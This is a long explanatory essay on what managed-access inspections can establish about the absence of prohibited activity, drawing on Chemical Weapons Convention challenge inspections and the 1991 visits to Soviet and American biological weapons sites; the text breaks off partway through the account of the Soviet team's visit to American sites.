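# What managed-access inspections can establish about the absence of prohibited activity

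## What a clean inspection shows about absence

Managed access is a form of on-site inspection in which the host (the inspected state or company) may limit what inspectors see, record or sample to protect unrelated secrets. The host may cover equipment and documents (shrouding), forbid cameras, direct the inspectors' route or restrict who answers questions. Diplomats developed the practice in the 1980s while negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. A chemical plant that obeys such a ban still has secrets, such as a process that competitors would like to copy, and so does a military laboratory. Nuclear inspectors adopted managed access in the 1990s, and more recent proposals would extend it to AI data centres.

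The same limits also suit a host that is breaking the rules. When inspectors working under them find nothing, governments have to decide how far that result supports an absence claim, a statement that a banned activity is not or was not taking place within a stated scope and period.

### Declared sites and undeclared ones

Most inspections are routine. A state reports certain sites under a treaty, and inspectors visit these declared sites to compare what they find with the report. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for civilian nuclear material and calls the system safeguards. According to the IAEA's glossary, inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at sites that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. They may then go only to points that the agency and the state have agreed on beforehand. The agency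 can make some of these visits unannounced.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any member state that suspects a violation can request a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The treaty leaves the inspectors and the host to negotiate how much access the inspectors get inside the site. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts, describes these inspections as a "safety net" for violations at sites that routine visits never reach.

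The two kinds of visit reflect two questions about a declaration, whether what it says is true (correctness) and whether it leaves anything out (completeness). Inspectors can test correctness by going to the listed sites and counting. Completeness is much harder to test because a missing item is not on the list. In the early 1990s, the agency set out to get better at testing completeness after undeclared nuclear work was discovered in some states that had accepted full safeguards. IAEA (2013), a report to the agency's governing board, claims that the agency has both a right and an obligation to verify completeness as well as correctness.

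*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that, despite its obligation, the agency has no comprehensive, independent process for locating undeclared facilities, and that tips from national intelligence services appear irreplaceable. It adds that the agency does not report the absence of undeclared facilities in states that have only the basic safeguards agreement. An additional protocol gives inspectors more information and access, which improves their chances of finding such facilities.

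### No evidence, a good fit, and absence

Suppose a state declares a plant that makes 400 tonnes of pesticide a year, and inspectors walk through it and see no nerve agent. That result is "no evidence found", and its worth depends entirely on how thoroughly they could look. The result is stronger if they also audit raw material purchases, production logs and shipments, and all of these are consistent with 400 tonnes. The evidence then fits the declaration, and a manager who diverted chemicals would have had to falsify several sets of records so that they agreed with one another. But governments usually want to know that nobody in the country made nerve agent that year, and even a perfect audit of one plant can't establish that, because it doesn't cover any other building.

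Official conclusions can obscure the difference between finding no evidence of prohibited activity and showing that there is none. The IAEA's "broader conclusion" states that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities. To reach it, the agency must first find "no indications" of diversion from declared stocks, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared material or activity anywhere in the state. It then judges whether these three findings, together with everything else it knows, justify the positive statement. It draws this conclusion only for states with an additional protocol in force, and it disclaims absolute assurance. The chemical weapons experts at Tucker's workshop wanted any state requesting a challenge inspection to make clear that a failure to find proof does not imply full compliance.

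So a great deal hangs on whether inspectors would have found evidence had there been any.

### What has to go right

Detection probability is the chance that an inspection finds evidence of a violation if there is one. The IAEA glossary builds it from two parts: the chance of picking a defective item, or of looking while traces of an event persist, and the chance of recognising the defect on measurement. For managed access it helps to cut more finely, into four factors:

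- **Site:** given that there is a violation, the inspectors visit the place where it is.
- **Persistence:** given that they visit the right place, the evidence is still there.
- **Access:** given that the evidence is there, the host lets them reach it and record it.
- **Recognition:** given that they reach it, they understand what they are looking at.

Each factor is the probability that one step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded, so the probability of detection is the product of all four factors and cannot exceed the smallest. If the team inspects the wrong site, for example, even an excellent laboratory will not detect the activity.

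A host that chooses the sites lowers the site factor, possibly to almost nothing. Advance notice lowers persistence. The chemical convention allows a host up to 108 hours between the team's arrival in the country and its access to the challenged site. Inspectors may check lorries leaving the perimeter, but personal cars are exempt. Tucker reports that one trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant coincided with a change of shift, when dozens of vehicles drove out and the inspectors could watch only the large trucks and tankers. How much notice matters depends on the evidence. A host can remove a filing cabinet by car, but inspectors can still learn what happened at a site from traces of nuclear material on walls and equipment, which is why environmental sampling (swipes, soil, air or water) is so useful.

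Guided routes and shrouding reduce access because the evidence may be in a room the team isn't shown or under a cover. A camera ban also reduces access because the team leaves without a photographic record. It somewhat reduces recognition too, since specialists at headquarters have no photographs to study.

Inspectors are less likely to recognize evidence when equipment is dual-use, meaning it serves both permitted and banned purposes. They may look straight at the evidence and see an ordinary fermenter or reactor vessel. Protective measures can similarly limit what instruments identify. For chemical inspections, Tucker describes "blinding" software that hides part of a sample's analysis to protect trade secrets. At its strictest setting, the chemist gets only a yes or no on whether the sample contains a chemical from the treaty's most restricted list, and cannot tell an exact match from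 a partial one, or even whether the machine is working. A newly invented agent on none of the treaty's lists would not show up at all.

Each of these factors should be given the value that a determined violator would leave, not an average over hosts who mean no harm. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) describes a case in which inspectors want to detect the diversion of fuel from a naval reactor by measuring the antineutrinos it gives off, while the navy wants to hide the reactor's power. As a compromise, the host may vary the distance between reactor and detector within a preset range. But the inspectors have promised to keep false alarms below 5%, and some of the permitted arrangements force them to set the alarm threshold very high. A host with something to hide will pick those arrangements, which reduce the detection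 probability to its minimum. The study therefore proposes designing for the worst case, so that the inspectors reach their required detection probability whatever the host does.

### From a clean result to a probability

Let p be the chance of a violation before the inspection, and d the detection probability. If an innocent host always passes, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a violation after a clean result:

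p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The numerator counts violators who pass the inspection, and the denominator counts everyone who passes. The two inspections below use illustrative inputs and start from the same 20% probability of a violation.

| | Inspectors go to the right site | Host chooses the site |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 1 | 0.1 |
| Persistence | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Access | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Recognition | 0.8 | 0.8 |
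| Detection probability | 0.576 | 0.032 |
| Chance of a violation before | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of a violation after a clean result | 9.6% | 19.5% |

If 200 of 1,000 hosts are violators, the better inspection catches about 115 of them. The other 85 pass along with the 800 innocent hosts, so a little under one in ten hosts with a clean result is a violator. The inspection at a host-chosen site catches only about six violators, so its clean result is nearly worthless as evidence, even though the inspectors were competent and may have spent just as long there.

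Even in the better column, the inspection only halves the probability of prohibited activity, from 20% to about 10%. That reduction is useful, but few governments would call 10% an assurance of absence. Reducing the probability from 20% to 1% would take a detection probability of about 0.96, which means each of the four factors would have to be about 0.99. The result also depends on the prior, since the better inspection reduces a prior of 50% only to 30%.

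Repeating an inspection helps only if the new one can detect what the old one missed. Two clean, independent inspections of the better kind lower the chance of a violation from 20% to about 4%. When the host chooses the sites, the failures are not independent, because a violating site that is off the host's list today will be off it next year. If there is a 10% chance that the list includes the violating site, even unlimited flawless inspections of every listed site, all clean, lower the chance of a violation only from 20% to about 18%.

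The scope of the absence claim also changes the numbers. If the claim concerns one building and inspectors visit it, the site factor is 1 by definition. The same visit may be strong evidence about the building but very weak evidence about the country. A host can truthfully publicize the finding about the building while hoping that its audience will take it as a finding about the whole country.

*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) includes a much more detailed model of an arms inspection, built around whether the host is cheating and, if so, by which method. Its figures for the measuring device's performance come from experiments, but the paper describes others as somewhat arbitrary. Real inputs are probably usually a similar mix, because engineers can test whether an instrument recognises plutonium, but no experiment yields the prior probability that a particular government is lying. The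 formula is still useful for comparing inspections, since a clean result from one with a detection probability of 0.032 barely changes any prior.

False alarms make less difference here. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the usual two error rates: the chance of an alarm when the host is acting legally and the chance of no alarm when it is acting illegally. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, which the IAEA gives as typical for its own statistical tests, the 9.6% in the table becomes 9.7%.

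### Who picks the sites

Inspectors can rarely visit every site. If they choose 10 sites at random from 50, and exactly one of the 50 is in violation, they have a 20% chance of visiting it. If five are in violation, the chance that they miss all five is (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46), or about 31%, so they have about a 69% chance of visiting at least one.

The IAEA turns the calculation round to find how many items to check:

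n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of items, D is the number of defective ones a violator would need, and β is the chance inspectors will accept of missing them all. Common settings aim for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of catching a defect. For the 50 sites, inspectors need 45 visits to have a 90% chance of reaching a violating site if there is only one, and 19 if there are five. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch a compact violation, though it works well when the violation has to be spread over many places.

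These percentages give only the site factor. For the single violating site, with 10 random visits and the other three factors from the better inspection, the overall detection probability is about 0.115, and a clean result lowers the suspicion from 20% to 18%.

The formula assumes that every set of 10 sites is equally likely to be chosen. If the host picks the sites, that assumption is false, and 10/50 is no longer the chance of visiting the guilty site. A violator will leave that site out, so the chance is zero whether the host opens 10 sites or 49. A right of veto causes a similar but smaller problem, because the inspectors can then draw only from sites the host did not exclude. Showing the host the draw early also weakens the inspection, because evidence may not persist until the inspectors arrive.

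The theory of inspection games studies this contest. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes the basic setting as an inspector with limited resources facing an inspectee who has an incentive to violate, and traces the mathematics to work by Dresher and others. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) recounts that Cold War arms control prompted this work, and notes that such games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which the players' best strategies are random. The inspector has to be unpredictable because a violator can work around a predictable pattern. When the host chooses the itinerary, it knows in advance where the inspector will go.

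Random selection can still be the wrong method. In the fictional case that Tucker's workshop discussed, the host offered access to five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen by lot, arguing that a clean random sample would clear the whole building. If a violation were confined to one room, the inspectors would have had a one-in-three chance of choosing that room. Participants thought that random selection suits identical storage bunkers, but several would have preferred to walk the whole laboratory with the doors open and then choose five rooms to search. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) supports this preference with the example of customs officers inspecting a ship with 5,000 containers. If each container has its own risk profile, the officers can use the profiles to decide which ones to open. Tips and satellite images can similarly help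 inspectors choose where to search, provided that the inspectors have this information and the right to act on it.

### When the host says no

Under managed access, a host may also refuse inspectors entry to a room. A refusal is evidence of a violation only if violators refuse more often than innocent hosts do. Suppose, again for illustration, that 60% of violators and 20% of innocent hosts would refuse entry to a certain room. A refusal then raises the probability of a violation from 20% to 43%. If 30% of each group would refuse, the probability stays at 20%.

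There is reason to think that violators refuse access more often than innocent hosts do. Tucker's experts judged that a violator would almost certainly not admit a team to a facility containing filled chemical munitions, because refusal would do less political damage than exposure. The British official John Walker told them that years of trial inspections at government sites had shown that no building is too sensitive for some form of access. If he is right, innocent hosts seldom need to refuse outright, and managed access makes a flat refusal stronger evidence of a violation by removing the respectable excuse for it. Partial limits are weaker evidence, because innocent hosts routinely shroud equipment, which managed access is designed to allow.

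The experts' point also makes clean results harder to interpret, because a violator who lets inspectors in has probably moved the munitions first. The persistence factor should therefore describe only violators who agreed to admit inspectors, and for them it may be well below 0.8.

The IAEA lists creating obstacles to inspectors' access among its concealment methods. It also counts denial of access to which it has a right as a possible anomaly, which might point to diversion or might just prevent a conclusion. A host that refuses access can offer alternative means, which are other evidence such as records or a visit to an adjacent location. Good alternative means restore part of the access factor for the refused room, but poor ones leave it near zero, and the inspectors' clean result then covers only the rest of the building.

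### Deterring without detecting

An inspection regime can deter violations that it would probably have missed. A state that gains G from an undetected violation and loses L if caught has no reason to try once the detection probability reaches G / (G + L). If L is three times G, a 25% chance of detection is enough.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes this calculation for a hypothetical agreement between two countries to restrain AI development. A country that secretly breaks the agreement needs 12 months to benefit, and verifiers make findings at random times at some average rate. In the model, about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average, are enough to deter cheating. At that rate, roughly 68% of attempted breakouts would still go undetected for the full 12 months and succeed. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as many findings. The model also sets an upper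 limit on verification, because neither country will join if the burden of inspections exceeds its gain from the deal.

Inspections also make cheating harder for those they do not deter. The concealment methods in the IAEA glossary include false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and nuclear material borrowed from another plant for the length of a visit. Each requires people and money, and creates more evidence that inspectors could find. The agency considers deterrence essentially impossible to quantify, but expects it to be stronger where detection is better.

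None of this makes a clean result more informative. With a detection probability of 32%, a clean inspection lowers a 20% prior probability of a violation only to about 15%. If the regime deters, it makes violations rarer, so the benefit belongs in the prior. The case for that lower prior depends on what the host stands to gain and lose and on whether it believes anyone would punish it, neither of which inspectors learn by visiting the site.

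## Chemical weapons: how managed access was negotiated, 1984–1997

Governments proposed challenge inspections before anyone proposed limits on them. In February 1984, the United Kingdom submitted *Verification and Compliance* to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that drafted the chemical weapons treaty. The paper argued for challenge inspections as a supplement to routine visits. That year Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft treaty with its own challenge procedure, and for years afterwards the United States supported inspections "anywhere, any time".

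In 1984 such inspections were a distant prospect. The United States and the Soviet Union had not yet carried out even routine inspections of each other, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Those began in mid-1988, under a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. As a chemical treaty came closer, governments had to consider which of their own sites a rival might ask to inspect. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) lists a nuclear missile assembly plant, a communications facility and a military command complex among the possibilities. Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, adds that a state could not plausibly deny that a secret site existed once another state had asked to inspect it.

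In May 1991 President Bush promised to destroy all American chemical weapons and to give up the right to retaliate with them once the treaty was in force. According to *Arms Control* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, this removed one obstacle to the treaty but left challenge inspections unresolved. In July the United States proposed an inspection procedure that allowed delays and restrictions. Britain, Japan and Australia co-sponsored it, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Eases Stand in Chemical Arms Talks* (1991) said the administration had changed its position to protect unrelated military secrets, and reported critics' warning that some secret poison gas projects could now escape detection.

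How far such restrictions lower the detection probability depends on whether inspectors can work around the secrets, which Britain had already begun to test.

### The practice inspections

By 1990 Britain had held six practice challenge inspections at government sites. They were meant to test whether the country could demonstrate compliance and still protect national security (Hansard, 1990). Cooper recalls that in the early inspections, inspectors had to fight for every bit of access, and when they got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious and demanded more access.

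The British answer was random selective access, in which the host decides what share of a site inspectors may enter and the inspectors decide which parts. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the team could enter any 20% of the bunkers. Some of the bunkers it chose contained nuclear weapons, so the inspectors waited outside while staff masked the sensitive features, with checks that nobody carried anything out. The inspectors then saw the weapons, but had no portable instrument to confirm that the payloads weren't chemical. Cooper thought that equipment available soon afterwards would have made this simple.

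At the second site, Britain designed and produced components for nuclear weapons. The hosts divided its most sensitive building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them, or about eight. They also shrouded objects that both sides could treat as too small to contain anything relevant to the treaty. Although one inspector was a nuclear scientist, these limits prevented the team from working out the building's purpose or what materials it handled.

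Cooper concluded that the inspectors' free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them, which is too strong for a small violation. If one zone in 40 contained weapons, a team that entered eight would miss them 80% of the time. The team would miss a stockpile spread over ten zones only about 8% of the time. Because the inspectors choose freely, a guilty host can't know which zone to clear, and even with weapons in a single zone it would run a one-in-five risk of exposure. A host's willingness to allow such an inspection is therefore some evidence of innocence.

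The host was honest in both of Cooper's cases. He describes no trial in which the hosts hid a mock chemical weapon and counted how often inspectors found it. The exercises showed that inspectors could enter a nuclear weapons site without learning its secrets, but they did not measure how likely inspectors were to detect a violation.

Reluctant governments mainly needed the first of those results. Britain presented its findings to the conference in July 1990 in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, and their influence is visible in the final treaty. The treaty includes five of Cooper's techniques, some in almost the same words: removing sensitive papers, shrouding equipment, logging off computers, turning off data displays and random selective access. Other countries also ran trials. France held one at an army ammunition depot in June 1990 and decided that it needed more practice,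 and Conference on Disarmament records list a report on two joint German and British exercises the following February. Tucker names eight countries that had held trials by 2002, all with teams of about ten people, whereas the workshop's fictional inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex needed 30.

### From the request to the gate

Part X of the final convention's Verification Annex sets out the procedure for a challenge inspection. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces Part X.

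The accusing state sends its request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the inspectors. The request identifies the country, the point of entry, the size and type of site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. It also names an observer, whom the accusing state may send if the host agrees. The request doesn't have to meet any particular standard of evidence. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 governments, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, a law journal article, points out that the host can't rightfully refuse, though some exceptions may narrow the inspection's scope.

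The host must be told the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry. For an undeclared site, the slowest timetable the rules permit from then on is as follows.

| Hours after the team reaches the point of entry | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | Inspectors reach the perimeter and take over the monitoring of exits |
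| 108 | Inspectors get access inside the requested perimeter |

A host that dislikes the requested perimeter may propose a different one, as long as it encloses all of the original. If the two sides can't agree, the host takes the inspectors to its own perimeter, where they may negotiate for another 72 hours before the host's perimeter becomes final. Those 72 hours and the 36 for travel make up the 108-hour deadline. Tucker's experts thought a host might want a larger area to keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings while they watched the exits, and to have more places to hide things moved out of the suspect building.

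Even with the minimum notice, a violator has 24 hours before anyone has to record departing lorries, and possibly another 24 before the inspectors do so themselves. The OPCW considered the host's own records "utterly lacking in credibility", according to Tucker. Once at the perimeter, inspectors may photograph and film the exits. The host can limit their searches of departing lorries, and people and personal cars are exempt from searches. Inspectors may also take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent without the host's consent, in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

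At most declared sites, the host must give inspectors access much sooner than at undeclared ones. It must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of the team's arrival, and access follows a briefing and planning discussion of no more than three hours.

The inspection may last up to 84 consecutive hours, unless the host agrees to more. Chemical analysis takes up much of this time. The laboratory takes four to six hours to set up, and inspectors who want results before they leave should collect their samples within the first 36 hours, at least 48 hours before the end. Tucker cites an OPCW estimate that a team can realistically collect and analyse five to seven samples on site.

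### What the host may hide and what it owes

To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons inside the perimeter, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- shroud displays, stores and equipment;
- log off computers and turn off data displays;
- restrict analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's three lists, called schedules, or the products into which those chemicals break down;
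- let inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of areas within a building;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

In return, the host must allow the greatest degree of access that its constitutional rules on property and searches permit. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to offer other ways to resolve the suspicion. It must make the same effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host may not use these protections to conceal a violation, but inspectors have difficulty telling whether it has done so when they can't see behind a cover.

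Inspectors negotiate with the host over photographs inside the site. In the practice Tucker describes, they could ask the host's staff to photograph anything ambiguous with an instant film camera, and each side got a print. The OPCW excluded digital cameras because digital images were too easy to manipulate. Inspectors also negotiate sampling, including how much of each result the software hides. The software has five levels of hiding, and a team can't easily change a machine's level after agreeing to it. The experts preferred to run full analyses with the host's representatives watching.

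National law can narrow access further. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the American legislation implementing the treaty lets the President block a challenge inspection and bars the OPCW from sending samples abroad for analysis. The treaty's supporters objected that blocking an inspection would violate a basic premise of the treaty, and that other countries might copy these provisions.

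The inspectors' main protection is their report, which must assess the access and cooperation they received and how far these allowed them to do their job. If they found no prohibited activity, readers can judge that result in light of the limits on the inspection. The host sees a draft and may ask the OPCW to withhold confidential information, but the OPCW decides. The inspectors establish facts, and the Executive Council has the central role in judging whether the host has complied (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Some of the treaty's negotiators had wanted each government to judge compliance for itself.

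Tucker's experts doubted that managed access reconciles the interests of hosts and inspectors as well as its supporters claim. Only hosts ask for it, and it offers inspectors few if any benefits. A host needs the inspection team's agreement to use a particular technique, but a team with 84 hours has little time to argue.

### One suspect building

Suppose a government suspects three violations at a 20-room laboratory on an undeclared military site: storing filled shells, making nerve agent in a pilot plant, and developing new agents in small quantities. Inspectors work under the slowest timetable and find nothing.

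The delay alone rules out most of what the inspectors could have concluded about the shells. With 12 hours' notice and another 108 hours before access, the host has had five days, and a lorry could have taken the shells away on the first. The inspectors can still establish that there are no shells at the site today, but not that there were none last week. The pilot plant is harder to remove without trace because its pipes, drains and ventilation may hold residues. The inspectors may therefore still be able to establish that nobody made nerve agent there last month, provided that they can take samples from those places.

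If the host removes papers and logs off the computers, the inspectors can still report what they physically saw. But they can't compare purchases of raw materials with output, so they lose most of their basis for claims about quantities and past production. The host may offer selected records as alternative means, but a violator would select harmless ones.

When a host shrouds an item, what inspectors can rule out depends on the size of the cover. A cover as big as a filing cabinet can't conceal a production line or a large stockpile, but it could conceal a single shell or a rack of flasks. Inspectors can therefore conclude that the room contains no large stockpile, but not that it contains no chemical weapons, unless the host lifts enough of the cover.

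Testing samples only for listed chemicals gives no assurance about new agents. The convention bans far more than the chemicals on its lists. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) already defined chemical weapons to include any toxic chemical, unless it was intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. According to Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the nerve agents called Novichoks were added to the lists only in June 2020, two years after someone used one to poison Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England. Before then, a sample containing a Novichok and no listed chemical could have passed the restricted test, although the treaty already banned Novichoks as weapons. To look for an unlisted agent, inspectors would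 have to send the sample to an outside laboratory. If the sample came from an American site, the ban on exporting samples would require that laboratory to be in the United States, the country under suspicion.

If the host also limits the team to 20% of the rooms, the inspectors can vouch for only four of the twenty. They could still say with some confidence that no programme occupies half the building, because a random choice of four rooms would miss all ten of the programme's rooms only about 4% of the time. But they would have a four-in-five chance of missing a one-room laboratory. If only one inspector may enter, the team can probably still establish that there are no shells in view, since most inspectors would recognise a shell. Whether it can establish that a reactor vessel makes only pesticide depends on whether the inspector is a chemical engineer, because colleagues outside can't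 check the judgement without photographs.

Under all these restrictions, the inspectors can report that four rooms contained no visible munitions or production line when they entered, and that a few samples contained no listed chemical. They can say very little about whether the building has been used in a weapons programme. An honest host could have imposed all these limits to protect, say, the design of a radar.

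### Why nobody has asked for one

By the end of 2002 the OPCW had carried out about 1,300 inspections at declared facilities, according to its *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). No state had requested a challenge inspection when Tucker's workshop met that year, and OPCW (2012) recorded no requests for 2011. Bertha found that there had still been none by December 2021, the latest date with firm confirmation.

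Tucker notes that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty and that Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

One explanation is that requesting a challenge inspection is politically risky. Many governments would be insulted by a request made without private consultation first, but consultation warns a violator to start removing evidence. The accused state may retaliate with a request of its own. The accuser also has to give reasons, and the workshop's experts expected anything it told the Executive Council to leak, which could expose its intelligence sources. In 2002 the OPCW had no separate budget for challenge inspections, so each one would have taken money from routine work.

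Governments may also fear an inconclusive result. The experts thought that inspectors could realistically hope for no more than a "whiff of cordite", a pattern of discrepancies that suggests a violation without proving it. They expected an inspection to fail either because the request was too vague to guide the search or because the two sides couldn't agree on enough access to settle the question. In either case the accuser would suffer politically and the host would have a clean result to advertise. Bertha adds that the problem reinforces itself, because each year without an inspection raises expectations of the first.

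The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but deterrence can't explain why governments that suspected violations didn't request challenge inspections. Even after chemical attacks in Syria, governments created new investigative bodies instead. Political cost and the fear of an inconclusive result explain these cases better, because both give a government that suspects a violation reason to hold back.

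The experts at the workshop feared that an unused procedure would lose whatever deterrent effect it had. They wanted one or two challenge inspections a year and thought the first was long overdue, but they couldn't say how to bring this about. Some favoured requiring less evidence, although they expected many member states to object. They also warned that an unfounded request could do as much damage as no requests. Until a government requests a challenge inspection, the evidence on how well Part X works comes from exercises whose hosts volunteered.

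## Visits to Soviet, American and British biological sites, 1991–1994

The hosts of Britain's practice inspections were obeying the rules and had only legitimate secrets to protect. By contrast, the four Soviet institutes that British and American experts toured in January 1991 belonged to a very large illegal weapons programme. One of the officials who deceived the visitors later defected and explained how, so this is one of the few cases in which outsiders can compare what a team saw with what the host was hiding.

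The Soviet programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which does not provide for inspections. The convention allows work on dangerous microbes for medicine and defence if the types and amounts suit those purposes. A laboratory may therefore grow plague bacteria legally or illegally, depending on how much it grows and for what purpose.

### Pasechnik's evidence

Western governments had suspected the Soviet Union of having a biological weapons programme since 1979, when anthrax leaked from a weapons factory in Sverdlovsk. Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, recalls that Britain and the United States had much intelligence by the mid-1980s, but none credible enough to persuade their leaders. Kelly, a British microbiologist, was the only person to take part in all the visits described below.

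In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, travelled to France to look at pharmaceutical equipment and then defected to Britain. His institute belonged to Biopreparat, which the Soviet government had set up in 1973 as civilian cover for weapons research and production. Christopher Davis, a British defence intelligence officer, told Frontline (*Dr. Christopher Davis*) that Pasechnik described a huge secret network whose weapons included plague and smallpox for use against whole populations. According to The Guardian (2001), Pasechnik's listeners were cautious at first because the West knew little about him.

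The British and American ambassadors confronted the Soviet foreign ministry in April 1990, and later that year President Gorbachev invited the two countries to visit Biopreparat sites. The governments then negotiated over the length of the visits, the boundaries of each site, recording, vaccinations and the size of the team. Kelly says these talks gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

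Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, became first deputy chief of the Soviet agency Biopreparat in 1988 and took charge of preparing for inspections. According to his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), his staff drew up blueprints for a fictional defence plant to explain why Soviet laboratories had far more high-containment space than foreign ones. They also wrote a manual of likely questions, with answers for employees to memorise. When a colonel warned that only the most gullible visitor would believe that the giant fermenters and test chambers were for making pesticides, Alibek told him to work on a better story.

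Kelly and Alibek disagree about who chose the four institutes. Kelly says the visitors wanted them because Pasechnik knew them well. Alibek says the foreign ministry left the choice to Biopreparat and that he picked sites that mixed civilian and military work, avoiding two where large industrial fermenters would have revealed the programme. Both could be true if the visitors proposed sites the hosts were willing to expose, but each account rests on one man's memory. The Soviet defence ministry refused to open any of its own laboratories, so the team could not find out what was in them.

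### Four institutes in January 1991

Alibek counted 15 visitors, who had two weeks for the trip and two days at each institute. The hosts banned video and took any photographs themselves. Alibek says the hosts also planned to waste as much of the visitors' time as possible. The bus driver had orders not to hurry, and the institutes stocked up on vodka and cognac.

At the Institute of Immunology in Lyubuchany, south of Moscow, the director talked for most of the first morning and then served a large lunch, which left a few hours for the inspection. Alibek at first stopped Davis from using a tape recorder but gave in after an argument. The visitors found little, although Davis noticed guns on the wall of a guardroom. Kelly says all four institutes did weapons research, but Alibek recalls mostly theoretical and defensive work at this one.

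Obolensk, also south of Moscow, was a much larger centre for research on bacteria. Its director told the visitors that they could go wherever they liked, but that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend a couple of weeks in quarantine, which would have used up the rest of the trip. Kelly records that the team did not get into the plague laboratories or some of the rooms for testing aerosols. According to Alibek, the quarantine was unnecessary because he had ordered the whole site disinfected.

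The team reached an explosive test chamber, a steel room in which staff set off charges to spread microbes through the air. The light didn't work, and when Davis took out a torch, one of the hosts grabbed it and would not let go for several minutes. Once the visitors could use the torch, they saw dents in the steel. Their guide said workmen had made them while hammering a badly fitting door into place. Davis also noticed a tube for exposing animals' heads to whatever was in the chamber.

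Davis and Alibek both tell the story of the torch. Alibek, who heard it from the guide, adds that the guide had forgotten his prepared answer, which was that the institute did use explosives, but only to learn how to protect soldiers from biological aerosols. That answer would have been much harder to refute than the story about the hammers, because a country preparing its defences might well run such tests.

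The third site was Vector, a virus research centre at Koltsovo in Siberia. The visitors saw steel fermenters that, according to Alibek, were larger than any Western company would use to make vaccines. Davis saw sophisticated aerosol test chambers. When his group asked about smallpox, which the Soviet Union had agreed to keep only at an institute in Moscow, the hosts held the group in a room for an hour or more while telephoning for instructions. Kelly reports that technical staff admitted to smallpox research and that senior officials then contradicted them.

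The team asked to take air samples and wipes, which might have settled the matter. Alibek replied that he would need permission and that they were welcome to wait for it, and they dropped the request. He had feared for months that they would bring equipment to detect viral DNA, which he thought would have given them irrefutable evidence of smallpox, but they had brought none.

Alibek says the hosts kept the visitors on the ground floor of one main laboratory, below the floors where staff worked on smallpox, Ebola and Marburg viruses. Davis believes his small group entered the two buildings where Vector produced and tested smallpox. The two men may be describing different buildings, or one of them may be mistaken.

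The tour ended at Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad. After Pasechnik defected, officials had decided to destroy everything there related to weapons, and Alibek expected no trouble. But he had forgotten a mill, too heavy to move, that used a powerful blast of air to grind dried microbes into fine powder. A deputy director told the visitors it was for milling salt. Kelly also saw test chambers there that the hosts passed off as agricultural equipment.

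The clean-up removed most portable items but left the mill, the steel chambers and buildings designed for very dangerous microbes. Persistence, one of the four factors, was low for cultures and papers but high for heavy equipment. Recognition was difficult for heavy equipment because almost every item had some peaceful or defensive use.

Davis told Alibek over dinner at Obolensk that the team didn't believe a word the hosts were saying. Biopreparat still reported success to its superiors, on the grounds that the visitors had become suspicious but couldn't prove anything. Kelly agrees that the visits produced no "smoking gun".

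### A Soviet team in America

The Soviet government had asked for visits in return, and in December 1991 it sent 13 people, including Alibek, to four American sites. Three of the sites had been part of the American biological weapons programme, which President Nixon ended in 1969: Fort Detrick in Maryland, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. The fourth, the Salk Institute's site in Swiftwater, Pennsylvania, made vaccines for the armed forces.

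The Soviet visitors expected to be deceived. At Fort Detrick they insisted on seeing a round building that Soviet intelligence had identified from satellite photographs as a possible test chamber. It contained a pile of grey powder, which the hosts said was salt for icy roads. The head of the military group tasted it and confirmed it was salt. Another officer climbed onto a bench and began removing ceiling tiles. At Pine Bluff, a colonel stopped the bus to climb a water tower.

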